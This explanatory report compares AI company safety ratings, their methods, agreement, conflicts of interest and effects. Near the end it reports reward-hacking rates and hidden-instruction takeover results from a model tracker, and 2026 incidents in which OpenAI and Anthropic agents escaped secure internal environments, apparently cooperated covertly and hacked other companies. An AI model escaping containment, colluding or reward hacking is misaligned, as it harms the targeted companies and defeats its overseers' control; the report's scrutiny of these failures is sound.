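The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may ask more questions about a model before they buy it, though Wan and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency. The index's five Frontier Model Forum members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

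A company can release its models' weights without being open about other things. Among companies that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 for transparency, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which have far more influence, averaged 30.

Anthropic met all but two of the indicators that OpenAI met, plus others, even though OpenAI wrote a report and Anthropic didn't. The exceptions were a reward programme for people who find flaws in a developer's AI and a policy on keeping and deleting users' data.

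Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effect. They publish many test results, but outsiders often can't reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model trained on the questions can get a misleadingly good score.

Kevin Klyman, one of the paper's lead researchers, took a role at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this and write that the team had finalized every score by then, that he took no further part in the project, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

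### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman, working alone, scored Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek on his website, AI Lab Watch. His subject was narrower than Stanford's. He worries that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so he listed actions that companies could take to make one less likely and collected public information on what they were doing. He used these actions as criteria, grouped them into categories, and weighted both the criteria and the categories by how important he thought they were at the time.

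Stein-Perlman (2025) set demanding standards. Under planning, he asked companies to prepare for the possibility that dangerous abilities appear soon and that safety is not easy. In July 2025, he gave Google DeepMind 26% for this, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1% and the other four companies zero.

Under security, Stein-Perlman asked companies to prepare to protect their model weights and code by the time AI massively speeds up research. The protection had to withstand even "top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions", which in practice means the best state hackers. He gave no company more than 5%. A company with that score could still be well protected against ordinary criminals, because he was measuring readiness for a much harder problem.

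When Stein-Perlman launched a rebuilt version of the site, he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. One reader called it silly to give a score based on guesswork and asked what 100% or 50% would mean. Another asked why, in that case, the site had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute.

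A figure like 26% suggests more precision than one person's reading of public information can have. But even without the exact figures, readers learn that the rater thought most of the seven companies had done next to nothing to plan for a bad scenario, and they can look up the evidence behind that view.

A single scorer has an advantage over a panel because the same person applies the same standard to every company. The Future of Life Institute can't promise this, because not all its reviewers grade every domain. The disadvantage is that nobody knows whether a second scorer would have agreed.

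AI Lab Watch depended on Stein-Perlman to keep it current. In September 2025 he posted a notice that he was no longer maintaining the site and might return or hand it to someone else. He gave no reason in the notice. His scores therefore predate Anthropic's policy rewrite of February 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which used AI Lab Watch for part of its record of safety research, would have needed another source for anything published after he stopped.

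### Do the test results support the conclusion?

Stein-Perlman also ran a companion site, AI Safety Claims, where he examined the reasoning in companies' system cards and other safety reports. He summed up his view in the title of a June 2025 *AI Lab Watch* post, "AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims".

In a hypothetical example of such a gap, a company reports that its model did better than most biologists at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, then concludes that the model would give no significant help to someone making a biological weapon. Both statements could be true, perhaps because the hardest part of making a weapon is physical skill. But the company has to make that argument. It should also say what test result would have led it to the opposite conclusion, because the test isn't evidence of safety if no result would have done so.

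Other methods can miss this problem. The company would get a point in Stanford's index for publishing the evaluation, and credit on SaferAI's checklist for having promised to run one. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers can mark a company down for weak reasoning, but they have nine companies and 37 indicators to consider and can easily overlook the argument about a single test. Checking that argument takes someone who knows the subject and is willing to read the report line by line.

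### A rubric for judging whether a framework would work

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, all at GovAI, proposed a way to grade companies' frameworks. Only four companies had published one at the time. The paper cites an earlier rapid review, in which Stein-Perlman and others compared the statements that companies published before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit with 42 safety practices that the UK government had proposed.

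The rubric has seven criteria, which its creators break down into 21 indicators:

| Category | Criterion | Question for the grader | One of its indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | If the company followed the framework, would risks stay acceptable? | Experiments or case studies that support the measures |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does the framework allow for uncertainty? | Safety margins |
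| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | Skills within the company |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely is the company to comply? | Rewards and penalties for staff |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Can the responsible staff do their job? | Freedom from interference by, for example, the product team |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | Clear wording |
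| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do outsiders examine the framework? | Audits of how the company carries it out |

Graders give a framework a letter from A to F, including E, on each criterion. The grade depends partly on whether the company's effort matches the stakes. A framework gets a C if it satisfies the core of a criterion but the effort falls just short of what the stakes warrant. It gets a D if it satisfies the criterion only partially and needs major improvement.

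The main difference from SaferAI's checklist is that graders consider whether a framework would work and whether the company would follow it, as well as what it contains. Anthropic's early promise to test its models every three months was precise, so it would do well on a checklist. A grader judging feasibility would also ask whether the company had enough staff to test that often. Anthropic's later move to six months suggests the original interval was too ambitious.

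A company that promises almost nothing could get an A for feasibility, because its commitments are very easy to meet. Its credibility grade should be low, since a framework with hardly any commitments won't keep risks acceptable. But this only helps if readers can see the two grades separately.

Alaga and colleagues advise against giving a single overall grade. They describe a framework that gets an F for both credibility and robustness and an A for the other five criteria. If an A is worth 5 points and an F is worth 0, the average is 25 / 7 = 3.57, which rounds to a B. Yet even if the company followed this framework faithfully, it wouldn't keep anyone safe.

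If someone does want an overall score, Alaga and colleagues suggest multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance instead of averaging them. A zero for effectiveness then makes the total zero. They also attach a weight to each category so that some can count for more:

(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

Multiplying the scores solves the first problem, but the weights in this formula can't change the ranking because they multiply every company's total by the same amount. Suppose one framework scores 4 for effectiveness and 2 and 3 in the other two categories, while another scores 2, 4 and 3. Both totals are 24, and doubling the weight on effectiveness raises both to 48, even though the first framework is much more effective. Raising the scores to different powers would fix this. With effectiveness squared, the first framework gets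 96 and the second gets 48.

### Three ways to use the rubric

Alaga and colleagues graded only invented frameworks, to show what the results might look like. They suggest that others could apply the rubric through surveys, structured discussions or audits.

In a survey, independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade each criterion separately, and the organiser publishes the averages. Alaga and colleagues suggest also reporting how much the grades varied and the experts' reasons. The panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) worked roughly this way, but it had only seven members, and the institute doesn't publish the spread of their grades.

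The structured discussion, known as a Delphi study, begins with the same survey. The experts then see one another's anonymised grades and reasons, discuss them at a workshop and may change their minds. This can reveal that two people disagreed only because one had overlooked a passage. But a Delphi study takes a lot of organising, and participants may defer to the most prominent person in the room instead of following the best argument.

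In an audit, the graders can read confidential documents, interview staff and may watch safety tests in person. Only an audit lets them assess the adherence criteria well. A framework can name the person in charge of safety, but graders can't learn from it whether the product team regularly overrules that person. However, the company has to agree to the audit, and the graders will probably have to sign confidentiality agreements, which could limit what the public learns.

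The rubric has other weaknesses, most of which Alaga and colleagues acknowledge. Terms like "robustness" are hard to measure, so graders may disagree, particularly about the middle grades. Few people know enough to grade credibility. A company that gets a D learns what is weak but not how to fix it, whereas SaferAI suggests an improvement with every score.

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute grade frameworks with SaferAI's criteria instead of the rubric, but the two sets of criteria overlap on some points, such as who oversees risk management and whether outsiders review it.

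### Berkeley's assessment of four companies

In April 2026 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the companies followed these practices to varying degrees. The group called for better documentation and stronger controls in several areas, including assessing risks and managing models after release.

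The standard was probably Berkeley's own *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (2025), a guide to managing the risks of general-purpose AI, but eWeek doesn't name it. eWeek also doesn't report any scores or say which company did best, so readers can't use its account to rank the four companies. The request for better documentation fits the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the same companies' frameworks.

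### The methods side by side

The table covers ratings of companies and their policies. It leaves out METR's comparison of frameworks, which has no scores, and Gray Swan's tracker, which covers individual models.

| Rating | Evidence | Who scores | Weights | Scale | Last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | Public documents, questionnaire answers, press reports and benchmarks | Seven outside experts | Equal for the six domains, and up to each reviewer within them | A to F | July 2026 |
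| SaferAI's ratings | Safety frameworks | SaferAI's researchers | Fixed and published, for 65 criteria | 0 to 100% | July 2026 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Companies' reports and public information | University researchers | Equal, for 100 indicators | 0 to 100 | December 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | Public information | Zach Stein-Perlman | His view of each item's importance | 0 to 100% | September 2025 |
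| White House commitments, Wang and colleagues | Companies' own public documents | Two researchers, with the team settling disagreements | Equal, for 30 items | 0 to 100% | 2025, with evidence to December 2024 |
| GovAI's rubric | Frameworks, plus internal information in an audit | Outside experts or auditors | None | A to F on each of seven criteria | 2024 |
| Berkeley's assessment | Not reported by eWeek | A group at UC Berkeley | Not reported by eWeek | Not reported by eWeek | April 2026 |

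## Whether the ratings agree and whether they measure safety

A ranking of companies is more believable when two raters using different methods and separate evidence arrive at much the same order. Five of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored for SaferAI also appear in the AI Safety Index.

### Ranks for the five shared companies

The ranks below count only these five companies, with each rater's overall score in brackets.

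| Company | SaferAI's paper | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (34%) | 1 (2.67) | 1 (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 2 (33%) | 2 (2.31) | 2 (2.28) |
| Meta | 3 (21%) | 5 (1.10) | 4 (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 4 (20%) | 3 (2.08) | 3 (2.01) |
| xAI | 5 (16%) | 4 (1.17) | 5 (0.65) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. To calculate it, take the difference d between each company's two ranks, square it and add up the squares. For n companies, the correlation is:

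1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

With five companies, the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120. The companies' ranks in SaferAI's paper and the December 2025 index differ by 0, 0, 2, 1 and 1. The squares of these differences sum to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. For the July 2026 index, the differences are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, the squares sum to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Five companies are too few for these seemingly high figures to show much. They can be ranked in only 120 ways. Fourteen of those rankings have a correlation of 0.7 or more with SaferAI's, and five of those 14 reach at least 0.9. Two raters who ranked the companies at random would therefore reach 0.7 about 12% of the time and 0.9 about 4% of the time.

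The raters agree that Anthropic and OpenAI lead, but there is hardly any evidence that they agree about the other three companies. For those three, the correlation is −0.5 with the December index and 0.5 with the July one.

The correlation rose from 0.7 to 0.9 because Meta overtook xAI in the index, where xAI had been just 0.07 points ahead. Nothing else in the index's order changed, and SaferAI's scores are the same in both comparisons, so the rise doesn't mean that the raters' views converged. An ordinary correlation, which takes account of how far apart the companies' scores are, rises only from 0.83 to 0.87.

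The lower figure is also fairer, because it compares grades for much the same documents. Anthropic still had the policy that SaferAI scored when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the December edition on 8 November 2025. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 and revised the new one three times by 26 May, a week before the cut-off for the July edition.

SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, and even a small change in how it ranks the companies would alter these results. If Anthropic had fallen just behind OpenAI because of its weaker promise to pause, the correlation with the July index would be 0.8. If Google DeepMind had passed Meta instead, the correlation would be 1.

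Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments provides a third set of scores and shares no indicators with either rating. OpenAI scored highest, followed by Anthropic, Google and Meta, while xAI had not signed the commitments. For these four companies, the study's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the July index and 0.6 with SaferAI's paper. The study's evidence ended in December 2024, so Anthropic and OpenAI have led on at least three different sets of questions over about eighteen months, which supports their position better than either correlation does.

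### Scope, measurement and weights

Investors have had to deal with conflicting ratings for much longer. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. By sorting all the agencies' indicators into one set of categories, Berg and colleagues could divide the disagreement into three parts:

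- Scope is what a rater counts. One agency includes lobbying, for example, and another leaves it out.
- Measurement is how a rater judges something that both of them count. One agency might assess how a company treats its workers from staff turnover, and another from the number of court cases.
- Weights are how much each item matters in the total.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for 6%. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency with a good opinion of a company overall tended to give it good marks in individual categories, which they called a rater effect.

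Those percentages come from hundreds of companies in many industries and don't apply to five AI developers. But the same division helps explain why Meta ranks above Google DeepMind in SaferAI's paper and below it in both editions of the index.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to differences in what the ratings cover. They scored only safety frameworks, and Meta's contains more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. Other raters also consider safety research and model cards, where Google DeepMind does better. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues argue that such assessments "complement rather than contradict each other".

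Most of Google DeepMind's lead over Meta in the index comes from domains that SaferAI doesn't score. In July 2026, Google DeepMind had a higher letter grade than Meta in all six domains. Converted into grade points, these leads add up to 5.4. Safety Frameworks, the one domain that SaferAI also scores, contributes 0.3 points, and the other five contribute 5.1, or 94%.

But Google DeepMind also beat Meta in the domain that covers the same ground as SaferAI's checklist. In December 2025, the panel gave Google DeepMind and Anthropic a C+ for their safety frameworks and Meta a D+. SaferAI had scored Anthropic 34%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. A difference in scope can't explain the disagreement, because both raters were grading frameworks on risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance.

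Different weights could have reversed the order of Google DeepMind and Meta, but they could hardly have produced such a large gap. Google DeepMind outscores Meta in only one of SaferAI's dimensions, risk treatment, by 27% to 20%. It would move ahead of Meta overall if risk treatment counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter and the other dimensions shared the rest equally. Even if only risk treatment counted, Google DeepMind would lead by seven points, half the gap between it and Anthropic in SaferAI's totals.

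Most of the disagreement over the two frameworks must therefore be about measurement. The panel and SaferAI judged similar text differently. In the July edition, reviewers called Google DeepMind's way of matching its security to levels defined by the research organisation RAND "sound". They praised Meta's threat modelling, as SaferAI had, but thought its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. Raters' opinions of a company may also affect their scores. For example, someone who respects Google DeepMind's safety research might read its framework more generously. Outsiders can't test this while the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

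SaferAI's scorers could be the ones who were too strict. They gave Google DeepMind an unexplained 10% for leaving risks out, which was enough to put it behind Meta, whose total is less than one point higher. The two ratings don't establish which company has the better framework, so a reader who wants to know would need to compare the passages.

Some disagreements about scope are also disagreements about values. Mistral told Axios that its customers decide how to modify its models and can add the controls they need. It also argued that letting a few firms settle safety questions in private is dangerous in itself, and that open models are a check on their power. The Future of Life Institute lists concentration of power among the harms that the benchmarks and incident records in its index miss. Mistral therefore has a point about what the index leaves out, but adding this harm wouldn't improve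 Mistral's poor results on the index's existing tests.

### Evidence that the raters share

Agreement is weaker evidence that ratings are accurate when the raters share sources. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain, and SaferAI gave the institute the evidence behind its own ratings. If SaferAI's researchers had overlooked a passage in OpenAI's framework and the institute's staff hadn't noticed, OpenAI would have scored too low in both ratings, and their agreement would have made the low scores seem correct.

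This overlap can't have produced the 0.9 on its own, because Safety Frameworks is only one of the index's six domains. Averaging the July letter grades for the other five gives Anthropic 2.52, OpenAI 2.06, Google DeepMind 1.94, Meta 0.92 and xAI 0.34. The order doesn't change, so the rank correlation with SaferAI's paper is still 0.9. The two raters' sharp disagreement over Google DeepMind's framework is more striking because frameworks are the area where their indicators overlap most.

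Other connections between the ratings are harder to remove. The institute took part of its record of safety research from AI Lab Watch, and Stelling and colleagues cite the site for the finding that Grok 4 exceeded the cyberattack thresholds in xAI's draft framework. Zach Stein-Perlman ran the site alone, and an error he made could have affected all three ratings.

Both raters read the same public documents and want companies to have numerical thresholds, outside audits and someone other than the chief executive who can stop a release. A company that writes long, specific policies on these points will do well with both, whether or not the policies make its models safer. Two raters who shared a different idea of safety, such as one focused on who controls the technology, might also agree with each other but rank the companies quite differently.

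The Future of Life Institute also presented SaferAI's ratings alongside its own index in *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?*, a newsletter with more than 44,000 subscribers. Many readers would take the two sets of ratings as separate confirmations that Anthropic leads.

### Grades and tested behaviour

Even if two raters worked independently and agreed, their grades might measure the quality of a company's paperwork rather than its safety. eWeek warns that the index's scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. It recommends using the index to judge how well an AI supplier is governed, not to choose between products.

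One way to check whether the ratings measure safety is to compare companies' grades for written policies with the results of tests on their models. The Safety Frameworks grades can be used for this because, unlike the overall index, they don't include benchmark results. In the July 2026 edition, eight companies have both a Safety Frameworks grade and benchmark results; Meta is left out because it has no benchmark results. The table gives the rank correlation between the two. A positive number means that companies with higher grades tended to have safer results.

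| Benchmark set | All eight companies | Without Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's dashboard | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| HELM Safety | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| TrustLLM | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.32 | 0.03 |

Companies with better frameworks tended to have safer models, but the strength of the relationship depends on the test. Unrelated rankings of eight companies would have a correlation of 0.64 or more about one time in twenty, so only the dashboard result is well above what chance might produce. Including Mistral raises every correlation because it failed on its framework and came last on all four sets. Without Mistral, the correlation almost disappears on AIR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse improper requests. Z.ai had the best AIR-Bench result although it had not published a framework. Google DeepMind's AIR-Bench average is probably too low, but correcting it to about 0.83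 would raise the correlations only to 0.44 and 0.19.

Even the strong result for the dashboard doesn't show that writing a better framework makes a model safer. A company with a large safety team can produce both a detailed policy and a well-trained model. The difference between correlation and causation matters more to a company that hopes to improve its models by rewriting its policy than to someone who only wants to predict which company's models behave better.

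Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker provides a later check on the grades, since neither rater had access to its results. According to iAfrica, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the first seven places for avoiding "reward hacking", or exploiting loopholes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 exploited loopholes in 4.1% of cases, and xAI's Grok 4.7 did so in 50.9%. These results fit the grades fairly well.

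Google DeepMind's results don't fit any single grade. Gemini 3.8 Flash did even worse than Grok on reward hacking, while Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the hardest models to take over with hidden instructions. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded less than 3% of the time against those two, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. Someone who chose or avoided a Google model because of the company's C could easily have been wrong about the danger that mattered to them.

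In the index's December 2025 edition, xAI was the only company to fail Current Harms. Grok mass-produced sexualised images around the turn of the year, after the evidence cut-off. The reviewers had rated the right company worst, though none of their seven indicators tested whether a model would make such images. This earlier event counts more in the index's favour, but a single success could be luck.

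### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the public learned of serious failures at the two companies with the highest grades. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, recount that AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share. (An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as running programs.)

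Anthropic's breaches dated back to April, before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, but Anthropic didn't disclose them until the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency. No reviewer working from public evidence could have counted them, which shows a weakness of the method. The institute acknowledges this limit in general terms when it writes that companies control what they disclose.

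The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, after the evidence cut-off. It can't count as something the reviewers missed, but it does test whether their grades said anything useful about what would happen next. (The grades in SaferAI's paper are older still and apply only to documents.)

The grades did badly when judged by the ranking. OpenAI and Anthropic shared the top grade for Existential Safety, the domain that includes how well companies monitor and control models used internally. OpenAI also led the Risk Assessment domain. On SaferAI's checklist, OpenAI scored highest for measures against a model that acts contrary to its developer's intentions.

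The same grades were fairly accurate in absolute terms. The top grade for Existential Safety was only a D+, and OpenAI's leading score on SaferAI's checklist was 30%. The Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers thought both companies were "risking an irreversible loss of control". It concluded from OpenAI's questionnaire answers that the period of broad internal use before outside testing finished was "largely unassessed". These scores and findings gave readers no reason to think that OpenAI had its internal agents under reliable control.

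The raters gave almost every company very low marks for control, so an incident anywhere in the industry would have seemed to prove them right. Those marks may be correct, but they do little to help readers tell the companies apart.

The best-graded companies might also have more known incidents for reasons other than worse safeguards. An agent has to be very capable to break out of a secure environment and into another company's systems, so weaker models may fail even with worse safeguards. An incident also becomes known only if the developer notices it, which depends on how closely it monitors its agents, and someone makes it public. A company with a weak model, poor monitoring and a habit of secrecy could therefore have no publicly known incidents.

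Without more information, the lack of known breaches at Mistral or DeepSeek is not evidence that they are safer than Anthropic or OpenAI. Suppose one developer gives powerful agents 100,000 internal tasks and reports three breaches, while another gives its agents 1,000 tasks and reports none. If both had the same failure rate, the second developer would expect only 0.03 breaches, so its clean record is almost no evidence about its safeguards. A fair comparison would require the number and type of tasks at each company, models of similar ability and equally thorough reporting.

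That defence is limited because more capable models need stronger containment, and the company that builds them is responsible for providing it. If OpenAI had better safeguards than its rivals but a far more dangerous model, its overall risk could still have been higher. Neither rater tries to measure overall risk directly. Both grade how well companies manage risk, so a company with a C+ and a very powerful model may endanger more people than one with an F and a weak model.

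### Conflicts of interest at the Future of Life Institute

The institute grades companies on some of the things it campaigns for. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Endorsing that statement is now one of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain, and answering the institute's questionnaire is another. Companies can also earn credit in this domain for supporting AI safety laws and for having leaders who talk openly about catastrophic risks.

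Supporting a ban is a political position, and a company could oppose one while sharing every safety test it ran. Placing the indicator under Information Sharing makes it seem more neutral than it is. The institute would lose very little by reporting endorsements separately and leaving them out of the grades.

The effect on the scores is probably small. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, the endorsement would add about 0.07 points overall, as much as answering the questionnaire. Moving from an F to an A on all four indicators would add 0.27 points, which is about the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind but much less than the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta. The endorsement could matter for Z.ai, which leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 points. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement, and any credit it received for this that Alibaba Cloud didn't might account for the lead.

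Some of the Future of Life Institute's recommendations also go beyond assessing what companies do. In the December 2025 edition of its index, it advised all the companies to publish a credible plan for controlling AGI or superintelligence, or to make clear that they did not intend to pursue such systems. It told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state AI safety laws, and urged several companies to consider signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These may be good ideas, but companies that disagree with them have reason to see the index as partly a campaign.

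The main safeguard is that the institute's staff don't award the grades. The institute also publishes the evidence, uses the same search procedures for every company, and includes a summary of Chinese law so that reviewers don't judge Chinese companies by Western norms. It says it chose reviewers partly for their lack of conflicts of interest, but doesn't explain how it checked for conflicts or which ones would have disqualified someone.

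The institute still chooses the reviewers and the questions, and several of the reviewers are openly worried about advanced AI. Axios reported that, in the week the July grades came out, Stuart Russell was warning a UN conference about models "blackmailing, deceiving, launching nuclear weapons in tests". David Krueger helped start a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Sneha Revanur leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and the panel grades companies partly on their positions on regulation.

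The reviewers may still be right. People who study a danger closely are often worried about it, and it would be hard to find a panel of experts with no opinion about AI risk. A shared worry would mostly lower every company's grades. It could affect the ranking if reviewers also favoured companies whose leaders sounded worried, but xAI failed Existential Safety despite Elon Musk's long record of warnings. Adding a few respected experts who think the risks are exaggerated, and publishing how far their grades differed, would answer the objection better than any statement about conflicts of interest.

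The institute also has old financial links to people behind the companies it grades. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, years before he founded xAI. Anthropic announced in 2021 that institute co-founder Jaan Tallinn had led the company's first large investment round. The largest known gift to the institute, cryptocurrency nominally worth about $665 million, came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum network.

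These links don't suggest an obvious favourite, since Anthropic came first and xAI failed. But readers should be told that a founder invested in the top-ranked company, even if he had no part in the grading. The institute's published methodology covers its reviewers' conflicts of interest but not those of its founders or donors.

### SaferAI, G42 and Gray Swan

SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest because it helped write G42's framework and then ranked it ahead of those from Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's help in two footnotes, but don't describe what the work involved or say whether G42 paid for it.

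Working with SaferAI could have raised G42's score even without favouritism, because an adviser who knows what a checklist contains can help a company write a document that fits it. Expert help may have improved G42's framework. But the score is weaker evidence of how well G42 manages risk on its own than a similar score would be for a company that had never worked with SaferAI.

SaferAI's main protection against bias is that it publishes its working, so readers can compare all 65 of G42's scores with those of other companies. More than one researcher also reviewed each score, though all of them worked for SaferAI. Asking someone outside the organisation to score G42, or listing the company without a rank, would have dealt with the conflict of interest more convincingly. The conflict doesn't affect the comparison with the AI Safety Index, which doesn't include G42.

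Raters that test models can also have commercial ties. OpenAI has named Gray Swan among the outside groups that tested its models, and iAfrica reports that Gray Swan developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. Its published results do not obviously favor its partners, since OpenAI's model had the lowest rate of reward hacking but Nvidia's was the easiest to take over with hidden instructions.

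## What ratings have changed, and their place beside laws and audits

A rater can't order a company to do anything. A grade changes what a company does only if the company's managers worry about it or learn something useful from it, and there is little public evidence that either has happened often.

### How a grade could change conduct

The most obvious way ratings could influence AI developers is through their reputations. An engineer with several job offers might avoid a company that got an F, a bank might choose another supplier, and an investor or regulator might start asking questions. Nobody seems to have published measurements of these effects.

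The best evidence of ratings' influence concerns regulators, and it is more about the raters' connections than their grades. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) maps the unsolved problems in managing AI risks and who should tackle them. Three of its co-authors came from SaferAI, and a fourth, Robert Trager, graded companies for the July 2026 index. Ziosi then wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026) with twelve others, advising on how to implement California's AI safety law. People who rate companies therefore work with people who advise lawmakers, but this doesn't show that a grade ever changed a lawmaker's mind.

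A rating can also give a company a list of specific gaps. The Future of Life Institute publishes one for each company and says the changes would take "relatively modest effort". That is true of publishing a whistleblowing policy, but less true of the institute's requests that OpenAI stop its leaders from overruling the Safety Advisory Group and that xAI build a substantial safety team. A list probably helps most when staff already want a change and need an argument to put to their managers. It will do little if the managers know about the gap and prefer to keep it.

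Finally, a rater can point out that a competitor already does what a company calls impractical. SaferAI's peer ceiling rests on this argument.

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, says the index is working. He told Axios in July 2026 that its questionnaire was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and pointed out that more than half of the companies had answered it. Outsiders can't check what companies discuss internally, and the share that answered had fallen slightly since December.

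Tegmark gave an earlier example that is easier to check. In Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card*, on the December 2025 edition, he mentioned Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as an improvement. Google may have disclosed more than before, but by July 2026 it still hadn't published the policy, and Google DeepMind's governance grade was a C- in both editions.

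### Whistleblowing policies

OpenAI was the only rated company with a published whistleblowing policy at the time of the July 2025 index, according to *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, an article on the Croatian technology site Bug. There had been only one earlier edition, so the index had had little time to influence OpenAI.

OpenAI more likely published the policy because of a scandal. In May 2024, journalists revealed that the company had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI has not given this as its reason, but it had a much stronger reason to reassure its staff than to satisfy a new rater.

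The index is more likely to have influenced Anthropic, which had no published whistleblowing policy in July 2025 but had one a year later. By then the index had compared it with OpenAI, which had already published its policy, and this is how a rating is supposed to work. But California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers, took effect in January 2026, so Anthropic also had a legal reason to review its rules in that period. The index may have contributed, but the timing can't distinguish its effect from that of the law or OpenAI's example.

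### Meta's framework

Meta published a fuller safety framework in April 2026, and its grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a D+ in December to a C- in July. Here too, the law is a likelier cause than the ratings. The Future of Life Institute noted that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. Mentioning those deadlines weakens the institute's own claim to credit for the change, which makes its account more credible.

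The content of Meta's framework also suggests that the company wasn't writing mainly for raters. Meta added detail on identifying risks and modelling threats, areas where SaferAI had already praised it. The framework still lacked measurable thresholds and audit arrangements, both of which raters had been asking for.

Three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, provide a rough comparison. They also received poor grades in December, and none had published a framework by July. If poor grades alone were enough to make a company publish one, at least one of the three might have done so. American law fits the pattern better because it bears more directly on American companies, although the three differ from Meta in many other ways.

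There is better evidence that the rating led to one smaller change. Meta answered the institute's questionnaire for the first time in 2026, though no law required it to. This shows that Meta was willing to cooperate with a rater, but not that it made its models safer.

### How companies reply to their grades

Companies have said little in public about their grades. After the December 2025 edition, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Reuters that the company would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*. xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what appeared to be an automated response. The other six companies did not immediately respond.

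Mistral gave the fullest reply in July 2026, when it objected that the index penalised open models. Tegmark told AFP, whose story NDTV carried, that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the questionnaire and got no answer. Mistral evidently cares a little about its reputation, since it disputed the result even after ignoring the questions. In their replies, neither Mistral nor Google DeepMind accepted a specific criticism or promised to fix anything.

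### Writing for the checklist

A company that wants a higher score can improve its practices or its documents, and documents are usually easier to improve. Amazon, for example, got 0% on both SaferAI criteria that require a risk tolerance with probabilities. If it published figures good enough for 75% on each, its total would rise from 17.75 to 21.25, level with Meta's, even if it didn't change how it tests models or safeguards.

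Thresholds can have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". SaferAI had earlier given xAI 21% for risk analysis, the same as Anthropic.

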